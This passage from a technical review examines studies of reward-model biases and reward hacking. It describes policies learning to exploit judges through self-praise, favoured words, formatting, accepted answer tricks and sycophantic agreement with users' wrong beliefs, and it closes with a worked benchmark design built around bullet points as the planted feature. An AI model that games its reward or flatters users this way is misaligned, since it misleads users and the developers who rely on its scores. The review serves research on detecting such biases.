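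The way they calculate the odds ratio may also create part of the pattern, because it pools answers from the first 60 steps, when both success and the feature may be becoming more common. For example, if success rises from 20% of answers in the first 30 steps to 40% in the next 30, and the feature rises from 10% to 30%, the pooled odds ratio is 1.33 even with no association between the two in either half. Training time is a confounder and would raise the odds ratio most in runs where the feature spreads early, such as the tone run with its onset at step 68.

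How often the policy produces the feature before training may matter more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two biases that never took hold were too rare in their datasets. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this with a larger experiment on mathematics problems. They used flaws the judges already had, such as accepting a lone curly bracket as a correct answer, and taught the policy to produce tricks that exploited them. Each of 14 tricks appeared at three different rates in the policy's initial training data, so the rate was independent of how easily the trick fooled the judge.

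Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each trick by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a trick, the first one it exploited had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in six of the 12 runs, and the policy's production rate alone in two. If the same holds in CHERRL, the start of exploitation should depend mainly on the feature's initial frequency, because the second judge should give the bonus nearly every time the feature appears. The comparison isn't exact, because Lyu and colleagues' tricks replace the answer, whereas a policy in CHERRL can add a friendly closing to a good answer.

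They also found exploitation only on hard problems. GRPO rewards each answer relative to the others in its group, and on a hard problem, an answer that uses a successful trick may be the only one the judge accepts. Differences in difficulty between VerInstruct and HealthBench could therefore also affect CHERRL's onsets.

The explanation for the format bias's slow spread rests on even less evidence. It spread more slowly than the biases in the other five runs, where the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time, compared with 95% for self-praise, 99% for tone and 100% for the favoured words. They conclude that a feature that is hard to produce is hard to exploit. That is plausible, but only one run was slow, and anything else unusual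 about that run would explain it equally well. A 66% success rate also gives the policy plenty of successes to learn from.

### Changing the size of the bonus

To check both explanations, Wang and colleagues repeated two of the six settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0.

| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words: onset | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| HealthBench, words: odds ratio, first 60 steps | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
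| HealthBench, words: steps from 20% to 60% of answers | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| VerInstruct, format: onset | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| VerInstruct, format: odds ratio, first 60 steps | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| VerInstruct, format: steps from 20% to 30% of answers | 140 | 140 | 143 |

The paper claims that a higher odds ratio goes with earlier onset at every α, but the table mostly contradicts this. The word bias always appeared first, so it should have the higher odds ratio, but it does only at α = 0.5. Over the first 30 steps, it has the lower odds ratio at all three values of α. Two settings are too few to establish a correlation in any case.

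The onset rule may also depend on α. If the gap thresholds stay at 0.08 to 0.12, they correspond to 27% to 40% of answers at α = 0.3 but only 8% to 12% at α = 1.0. A larger bonus would then give an earlier onset even if the feature spread at the same speed. This can't fully explain the earlier onset for the word bias, because the feature reached 20% of answers at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest.

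Wang and colleagues also say that α hardly affects how fast a bias spreads after onset. This is true of the format bias, but the word bias took about 50% longer to spread at α = 0.3 than at the other values. They take the small effect of α as evidence that the policy's ability is the limiting factor. But if more than tripling the bonus makes no difference to the spread of the three-part layout, the bonus may not be what is spreading it. The clean judge may also favour the layout, or the policy may drift towards it as its answers change in other ways. Counting how often the layout appears in the run without a bonus would help decide between these explanations.

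### How clean is the clean judge?

The clean judge is itself a language model, so any bias it has counts as part of the true reward, as with the stronger-model labels described earlier. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the clean score an "operational reference" and explaining that "unbiased" means only that the score leaves out the bonus.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the onset dates, because the clean score cancels out of the gap. The claim that quality stalls or falls is more vulnerable to it. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers, the policy trained to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus, even though it had scored almost ten points lower on the instruction-following benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard grader rewards some of the habits the policy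 learned, and their clean judge could do the same.

To answer this objection, two authors manually scored answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps using the judge's criteria. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, so the judge applies the criteria roughly as they would. But this does not test whether the criteria capture quality, and an average absolute difference doesn't show whether the judge was too generous to answers from late in training, which is the error that matters most here. Reporting the average signed difference separately for answers before and after onset would show this.

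A small check can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The judge's developers had tuned it on the small set, which probably explains much of the drop. Still, 24 steps are few for a claim about every stage of every run.

### A keyword that comes with better answers

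A feature can also spread when the reward model penalizes it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, often harmful answer that did not. They then tested four reward models that had played no part in this training. In the first test, each reward model compared two versions of the same answer, with and without "AI". In the second, it scored the answers that the language model wrote.

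| Reward model | Preferred the keyword version | Mean score, answers with keyword | Mean score, answers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.3 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

All four reward models usually preferred the version without the keyword, perhaps because repeating "AI" makes the text awkward. But they gave higher scores to the language model's answers that contained the keyword, because those answers were better. Using any of the four to select the best of several answers therefore made the keyword more common. This was not a scoring error, since the language model rarely produced a good answer without the keyword.

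To confirm that quality was responsible, Hahm and colleagues trained two more language models and a new reward model for each. When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share containing the keyword from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise.

A feature can become more common during training even if the reward doesn't favour it, and the matched pairs show whether the reward does. In CHERRL, the equivalent control is again a run with no bonus.

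Hahm and colleagues also trained policies on a reward model that had learned from confounded comparisons, which the text studies in the previous section did not do. GPT-4.1 had ranked the original model's answers by quality. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the higher-ranked answer had the keyword, and in 0.1% only the lower-ranked answer did. The reward model trained on these pairs preferred the keyword version in 77% of matched pairs, although GPT-4.1 preferred the version without it in 79%. Training the original model on this reward raised the share of its answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%.

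They then used the comparisons to train reward models for two other policies, in which the keyword had no link to quality. The keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These smaller increases are better evidence that the reward model passed on a bias of its own, because the keyword already appeared alongside good answers in the original model. Here too, a language model decides which answers are good, but ratings from 20 people showed the same pattern. The keyword appeared only in the best answer for 36% of prompts and only in the worst for 1.3%.

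### Sycophancy with checked answers

Questions with one correct answer can be scored without a judge of quality. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions in which the user first suggests a wrong answer. Before running any model, they checked the answers against primary web sources and confirmed 58 of the 64 in their largest set. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, receives a short factual text that supports the correct answer, and can choose only that answer or the user's. The same model is also the judge, and is instructed to reward agreement with the user.

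With only two possible answers, they could calculate the result of ideal training instead of training the policy. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer y by exp(β·r(y)), where r is the judge's score and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The policy initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. This rose to 37.7% at β = 4 and 89.5% at β = 8. The rise at β = 4 is consistent with the judge scoring the wrong answer about 0.74 higher than the right one, because exp(4 × 0.74) is about 19 and the odds of a wrong answer rose about 19-fold, from 0.032 to 0.61.

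Dandapanthula and colleagues then corrected the judge by replacing its score with the true one for every answer they had labelled. When they labelled 256 answers drawn from the original policy, the error rate after optimisation was still 33.5%, because 97% of those answers were correct and the labels exposed few of the judge's errors. Their own method, envelope sampling, favours answers that could become common under optimisation against a judge similar to this one. Half the answers it picked were wrong, and it reduced the error rate to 2.1%. Labelling answers from the policy optimised against the uncorrected judge gave 4.8%, so most of the gain comes from labelling the kinds of answers that optimisation produces. A check of CHERRL's clean judge would likewise be more informative if it concentrated on the answers that policies produce late in training.

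This experiment has much more reliable ground truth than CHERRL, but the policy chooses between only two answers, so it can't invent a new way to exploit the judge. Lyu and colleagues' mathematics problems have reliable ground truth and allow free-form answers. A program compares the policy's final answer with the known solution, and its results matched a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the policy gave the correct answer but didn't put it in the required box. A benchmark builder could add CHERRL's bonus to a judge of such problems and test whether a policy that learns to praise its own solutions also gets fewer of them right.

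## Measurements on released reward models

Experimenters plant cues such as blue diamonds and stock phrases because these are easy to insert and count. Publicly released reward models have biases that nobody put there on purpose. To judge how closely the planted biases resemble the natural ones, researchers need to know how a single feature affects a released model's scores when nothing else changes.

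### Rewriting an answer twice

The simplest way to measure how a feature affects a reward model's scores is to compare the average score of answers that have the feature with the average score of answers that lack it. If negative film reviews also contain more typos, this comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. A better method is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the feature changes. But Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2025) point out that the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

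Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite with the feature restored to its original value, then compare the two rewrites. The language model produced both, so its side effects should cancel. In one of their examples, the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score.

| Version of the review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
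| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points (−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0). RATE compares the last two rows instead, which gives an effect of zero.

The error from a single rewrite depends on where the typos are. If a review starts with a consonant, the rewrite adds the vowel and removes the typos, so the vowel appears to help. It appears to hurt when the rewrite removes both the vowel and the typos from a review that starts with a vowel. These errors would cancel in the overall average if there were equal numbers of both kinds of review and equally many typos in each. They don't cancel if the typos are mostly in the reviews that start with a vowel, so a single rewrite can bring back the correlation it was supposed to remove.

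Reber and colleagues proved that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects must be the same on average in both directions of rewriting, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful example, then delete it when asked to shorten the answer again. RATE would count the value of the example as an effect of length.

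RATE was validated on two effects that should be close to zero. The first test added more and more typos to reviews that start with a vowel. The estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. The second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores, while making the long reviews in the sample increasingly positive. The simple comparison's estimate followed this correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's did not change. However, a method that always returned zero would also pass both tests. Adding a fixed bonus to the score of every review that starts with a vowel would provide a known nonzero effect.

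On released reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. RATE estimates an average effect, so a feature that raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount would appear to have no effect. The counterfactual energy described earlier would detect such a feature.

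### Length, hedging and agreement

*One Bias After Another* tests five released reward models. Three are Skywork models built on different language models, one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older model built on DeBERTa.

The length test uses school mathematics questions. Each has a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 477. A model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy. The DeBERTa model chose the short correct answer no more often than chance but usually chose the wordy one. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently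 overcorrected.

One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, nevertheless tends to score longer answers higher on the public benchmark introduced in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), with a rank correlation of 0.27. Both findings can be true, because longer answers in the benchmark may be better in other ways. However, the wordy answers in the length test are single rewrites, so the measured effect of length includes the effect of any repetition or clumsiness that came with the extra words.

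Hedging is easier to isolate because a fixed template changes "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The order of multiple-choice options also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions.

In the study, deleting one direction per bias from a model's internal representation of the answer reduced the length, hedging and order biases, though the order bias fell clearly in only three of the five models. The effect of a planted stock phrase can be reduced in the same way. In one test, removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

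The same treatment did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Deleting the relevant direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Sycophancy depends on how the answer relates to the prompt, and confounders such as an opening phrase or a count of diamonds do not reproduce that dependence.

To measure it, the study used only questions where a model had scored the correct option highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

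| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Minimum effect of the suggestion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 23.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 57.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 20.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 19.6 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the minimum increase in the share of correct choices when the user suggests the correct answer instead of a wrong one. For DeBERTa, at most 36.7% of choices can be correct after a wrong suggestion, compared with 60.2% after a correct one.

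In the last column, the AllenAI model is by far the most sycophantic, and DeBERTa is about as easily swayed as the Skywork models. DeBERTa looks the most sycophantic in the first column, but even when the user suggested the correct answer, it chose that answer only 60% of the time on questions it had previously got right. Many of its original correct answers were probably lucky, so almost any change to the prompt would have produced errors. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a suggestion would show how much of each figure is due to instability.

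The study also reports that reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. It measures how well an answer fits a language model's style by how much more probability that model assigns to it than other language models do. The correlations with reward average about 0.1 in absolute value and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests provide, because the study did not edit the answers' style, and a language model's typical phrasing may be more common in good answers.

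### When agreement becomes more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user states or defends a wrong belief. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. A reward model that favours agreement on some questions does not necessarily make a policy more sycophantic overall.

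They then had another model write answers without telling it which side to take, and selected the best of several. Selecting from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the others. This is useful confirmation because answers written on instruction might have differed in quality as well as in agreement.

The average score does not always predict whether selection increases or reduces sycophancy, because selection depends on the highest scores. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the user and half correct them. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 10% are unusually persuasive and score 3, and the rest score 0, so the average for agreement is 0.3. Selecting the best of two answers reduces the share that agree from 50% to 30%. But a sample of 16 answers contains a persuasive agreeing answer 56%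 of the time, and a sample of 64 does 96% of the time, so selecting from these larger samples increases sycophancy even though corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. They proved that if labellers follow a Bradley–Terry rule, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the labellers' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. In that case, the reward model has learned the labellers' preferences correctly. This resembles the earlier case in which labellers like the feature, and differs from the diamonds and the stock phrase, which the original labellers never saw.

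### The same training data on two base models

Developers usually build a reward model by continuing to train an existing language model, called the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the base model's leanings survive this training. The researchers had ten released reward models score single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

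Released models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training on about 77,000 comparisons and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, mitigating the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

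Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons relevant to whether love is greater than freedom. When the data don't determine which answer a reward model scores higher, the base model's biases can. The three Skywork models in the table above also share a training procedure, yet they agree with wrong suggestions at rates from 24% to 43%.

This matters for planted confounds because the text experiments described earlier used only 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons, mostly with one base model each. A base model that already tends to favour long answers may need more counterexamples than others before it stops relying on length. The word test does not show how large this effect would be for length, but it is a good reason to repeat a planted experiment with at least two base models.

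### Cues that nobody planted

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In most subsets, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched the benchmark for surface cues. A language model proposed small programs that test for patterns, such as whether an answer contains a list. *UNMASK* kept the patterns that were associated with preferred or rejected answers in two separate parts of the data.

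The strongest cue they report is an apologetic refusal in the safety subset, where every answer containing one was preferred and the odds ratio was 161. Refusal is more than a nuisance feature here because it is also the correct response. Malik and colleagues built each safety item from one answer that declines the request and three that comply. A rule that always picked the answer that declines would score close to 100% without using the request. The best reward models' scores of about 97% therefore do not show that they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

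In the Focus subset, the cues are mostly length and formatting, and they mark the rejected answers. Malik and colleagues generated those answers from a slightly altered version of the user's prompt, so that they would miss the point of the original, while the preferred answers came from the unaltered prompt. This difference may have left traces unrelated to relevance. By contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava found no cues among 95 candidates in the subset on precise instructions, where a program checks whether each answer obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u".

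The best reward models score about 98% on Focus and only 66% on precise instructions. This gap would be expected if the models used the cues, but following precise instructions may also be harder to judge. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these cues. Their experiments on text classifiers show that such a test is necessary, because a model may not rely on every cue in a dataset. One classifier relied on nine of the ten cues in a logical inference dataset, and another relied on six. Neither relied on a cue with an odds ratio of 10. For RewardBench 2, shortcut baselines that use only length, formatting or refusal phrases would show how many points each cue is worth.

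Differences in general quality can also reveal which answer a benchmark counts as correct. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash write two answers for each user, one that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. The two were meant to be equally good otherwise, so a reward model given no information about the user should be right about half the time. Without that information, the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash itself, was right 72% to 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute such scores to an overlap between personal criteria and general taste. Human raters also found a difference in general quality, scoring the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

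### Choosing the best of several outputs

A benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the reward model will work. In 2024, Wen and colleagues questioned whether accuracy tracks later performance, and Frick and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the performance of trained policies when they built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Both studies use benchmarks without planted confounds, so their results apply only indirectly to benchmarks with planted confounds.

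Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection, using one policy's answers to questions from seven standard tests that covered areas including mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The average quality of the answers a model selected correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones for best-of-16 selection.

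A correlation of 0.87 across the full set of models is less helpful to a developer choosing among good ones. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, and the candidates' scores vary only a quarter as much as the full set's, the correlation among the candidates falls to about 0.40.

Ma and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for personal preferences and found a rank correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of two earlier personalised test sets. But they ranked only six reward models, and a random ranking of six models would reach 0.26 about one time in three. Their narrow confidence intervals cover each model's accuracy over roughly a thousand pairs, not the uncertainty in the correlation from having so few models.

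### Training a policy

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-n selection, partly because it depends on the sizes of the differences between scores, not just the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

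Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, even when both descended from the same pretrained Llama model. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

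The reported results use the best checkpoint from each setup, not the last one, so a policy that improved and then collapsed could look as good as one that kept improving. This may hide the kind of reward hacking that a planted confound is meant to reveal.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed such a collapse while studying reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for example). When each was used to train a copy of the same policy, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated.

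Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often made the right choice for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. They had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's explanation matched it. On RewardBench 2, the explanation did not match the reference for 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Their fidelity score counts a choice only if both it and its explanation are right.

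The paper reports that the fidelity score predicts policy performance far better than accuracy does. Its correlations between each metric and policy performance appear to cover seven reward models. The table compares them with correlations recalculated from the published scores of the six models other than RRM-32B.

| Correlation with policy performance | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
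| Accuracy, all seven | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, all seven | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Most of accuracy's apparent failure comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the fidelity score still does better than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller, and six models are too few to establish it. Still, accuracy did not reveal the problem with RRM-32B, which is the case a developer most needs to detect.

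It is less certain that bad reasons caused the collapse. The other six reward models all come from the policy's own Qwen3 family, so the mismatch in lineage that Malik and colleagues identified could also have caused it. Gemini-3-Pro's explanations are not a neutral standard either, since Gemini-3-Pro itself had the lowest mismatch rates on all three benchmarks. A model's written explanation also may not be the real reason for its choice. Editing the answers would test this more directly. If RRM-32B favours bullet points, adding them to the worse answer should change its choices more often than it changes Qwen3-14B's.

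## A worked benchmark design and the checks it should pass

The example benchmark in this section uses bullet points as the planted feature in answers to arithmetic problems. Bullet points are convenient because a program can add or remove them without changing a word of the answer. The benchmark is an illustration, not a published dataset, and its figures are calculated, not taken from experiments.

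### Four responses to each prompt

The prompts come in twins. In one, a shop has 40 mugs, sells 15 and then receives 10. In the other, the shop has 40 mugs, receives 15 and then sells 10. The correct totals are 35 and 45, and a program writes an answer for each:

- "The shop starts with 40 mugs. Taking away 15 leaves 25. Adding 10 makes 35."
- "The shop starts with 40 mugs. Adding 15 makes 55. Taking away 10 leaves 45."

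Each answer is correct for one twin and incorrect for the other. The program also makes a second version of each answer, with each sentence as a bullet point. Every prompt therefore has four responses: correct or incorrect, with or without bullets.

A training pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, and exactly one of the two has the list. The correct response has it with probability q. The true reward is 1 for the correct total and 0 for any other, and the label marks the correct response as the winner. If the builder wants label errors, they add them after placing the lists, so that list placement depends on which response is correct rather than which is labelled the winner.

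The four responses also form four other pairs, which the builder keeps for testing. In two of these pairs, the responses differ in correctness but have the same format, so they show how well a reward model judges correctness when lists cannot help. In the other two, the responses differ only in format, so they show directly whether a list raises the score.

RM-Bench is a published test set similar to this design, with a hard setting that controls for style. *SteerRM* (2026), a paper on removing format biases from reward models, reports that many reward models score near chance in that setting. In the mug benchmark, a model that relied only on lists would fail on every pair in which the incorrect response has the list. An accuracy of 50% on those pairs would mean either that the model uses both cues or that it has learned nothing, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs would show which.

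### What changes with q

The table shows what follows for 10,000 training pairs. The list-only rule always picks the response with the list.

| q | Pairs that contradict the shortcut | List-only rule, training correlation | List-only rule, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3,000 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 1% |

The builder can fix these counts exactly. If the program instead tossed a weighted coin for each pair, the number of contradicting pairs at q = 0.99 would usually fall between 80 and 120.

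On a test of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a model that guesses will usually score between 47% and 53%. Near 10% or 90%, the standard error is 0.9 points. These standard errors account for the random sampling of test pairs but not for differences between training runs, which can be much larger.

An ordinary held-out test is nearly useless at q = 0.99, because only about 10 of its 1,000 pairs contradict the shortcut. A better test has 500 pairs where the correct response has the list and 500 where the incorrect one has it, and reports the accuracy on each group, a and b respectively. The expected score at any other correlation is a weighted average of a and b. If a is 98% and b is 60%, a test with the training correlation of 0.9 would give 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2%, and a reversed test would give 63.8%. The difference between a and b, which Moya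 and colleagues call the spurious gap, measures reliance on the list. Each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.2 points.

### Models with predictable scores

Before testing any new method, the builder should run a few models whose scores are predictable. At q = 0.9, they should score as follows.

| Model | Training correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is told which response is correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
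| Sees only which response has the list | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reads the responses but not the prompt | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The model in the top row is small and has only two inputs, correctness and the presence of a list. If it fails, the labels may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the Bradley–Terry formula may be unable to represent the label rule, as in the earlier example with two sizes of quality gap. Difficulty reading the text can't be the cause, because this model doesn't read the text. In the mug benchmark, every pair has the same quality gap, so the builder can safely flip 10% of the labels at random. The best weights are then 2.20 for correctness and zero for the list.

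This check also shows whether the data contain enough information. With 10% of labels flipped and q = 0.99, the 100 contradicting pairs are still enough to estimate the weight on the list with a standard error of about 0.17. If a language model trained on the text fails at that setting, the small number of contradicting pairs does not fully explain the failure. More likely, the model recognises correct answers unreliably, so the list is useful to it as extra evidence.

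The list-only rule is the shortcut baseline. If it scores well above 10% on the reversed test, the builder has not reversed the correlation properly. The builder should also test other crude rules, such as picking the longer response or the larger total.

Testing a model that never sees the prompt shows whether any answers are recognisably wrong on their own. If the program made wrong answers by introducing arithmetic errors, as in "taking away 15 leaves 26", a reward model could detect the error without reading the question. The twins prevent this because each answer is correct exactly as often as it is incorrect. They also stop the rule about larger totals from working.

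The twin prompts also need the same numbers. If one mentioned 15 mugs and the other 20, a model could succeed by checking which answer repeats the prompt's numbers. Even with the same numbers, a model can match "sells" to "taking away" without calculating anything. That is acceptable in a benchmark about reliance on lists, but the benchmark shouldn't be called a test of arithmetic.

### Traces of editing

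Three-sentence answers about mugs don't look much like a chatbot's replies. A builder who wants longer and more natural answers will probably ask a language model to write them. If the language model produces incorrect answers by inserting mistakes into correct ones, only the incorrect answers will have been edited, and a reward model can pass all the tests above by detecting edited text.

To check whether the edits leave detectable traces, the builder trains a classifier to tell edited responses from unedited ones. If they leave none, its accuracy on 1,000 new responses, half of them edited, should be between about 47% and 53%. The classifier should be at least as capable as the reward models under test, because a weaker one could miss traces that they would pick up. If it can tell the responses apart, the builder can spoil some correct answers and repair some incorrect ones, so that edits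 no longer predict mistakes.

However, edits in opposite directions may differ in quality. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to add a behaviour to some answers and remove it from others. Two AI judges, GPT-5-mini itself and GPT-4.1-mini, then rated each rewrite from 1 to 10. With a plain editing instruction, GPT-5-mini's ratings averaged 9.4 for additions and 8.0 for removals. When the editing model first received the exact phrases to change, the averages were 9.6 and 9.3. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings showed a similar pattern.

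An edit can get high ratings and still change more than one thing. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the original answer contradicts itself about whether they can. The edit, which was meant to make the answer more direct, put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front. The reward model's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new answer is both more direct and clearer about the facts.

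### The control at q = 0.5

At q = 0.5 the list carries no information about correctness, so any gain from a debiasing method has nothing to do with the confound. Suppose an ordinary reward model scores 88% on the balanced test after training at q = 0.5 and 60% after training at q = 0.9, while a new method scores 92% and 70%. The method gains 10 points with the confound but also 4 points without it, so only the remaining 6 points are evidence that it resists the confound. With 1,000 test pairs, that figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the four scores are independent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's multihead model would have looked robust without this control.

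The same setting shows whether the task is too hard. If an ordinary reward model cannot beat chance at q = 0.5, we cannot attribute its failure at q = 0.9 to lists.

### Strengths found in real data

A benchmark with q = 0.99 is a stress test. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes such a test, a hotel benchmark whose irrelevant fields have a correlation of 0.99 with true value. To predict what happens in practice, the builder needs confounder strengths measured in preference data.

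Researchers often report such strengths as odds ratios. If exactly one response in each pair has the list, the odds of a list are q/(1 − q) among winners and the inverse among losers, so the odds ratio is (q/(1 − q))². It is 5.4 at q = 0.7, 81 at q = 0.9 and 9,801 at q = 0.99. Ravuru and Srivastava found an odds ratio of 2.0 for length in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, which would correspond to a q of about 0.59. Their strongest cue, the apologetic refusal, had an odds ratio of 161, which would correspond to a q of 0.93. RewardBench 2 is a test set, so a builder should repeat the measurement on developers' training data.

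The match can only be approximate. In the mug benchmark, q is how often the better response has a list, but real data show how often the response labellers chose has one, and that depends partly on whether they like lists.

### Training a policy

Pairwise accuracy can miss a small bias that has a large effect when the reward model is used to select answers. Suppose a policy answers correctly half the time and uses a list in 20% of its answers, whether or not they are correct. A reward model gives lists a small bonus that never outweighs correctness, so it scores the correct response higher in every test pair. The developer then uses it to select the best of 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer has a 10% chance of being both correct and a list, so 81% of prompts have at least one such answer. The reward model gives such an answer the highest score, which raises the share of lists from 20%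 to 81%.

The test pairs that differ only in format would also reveal this bonus, but their lists have only three bullets, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning might write thirty. A program can read the final total and count the bullets in any new answer, so the mug benchmark can measure both the true reward and the use of lists throughout training without an AI judge. The policy trained on the q = 0.5 reward model is the control, like a run with no bonus in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

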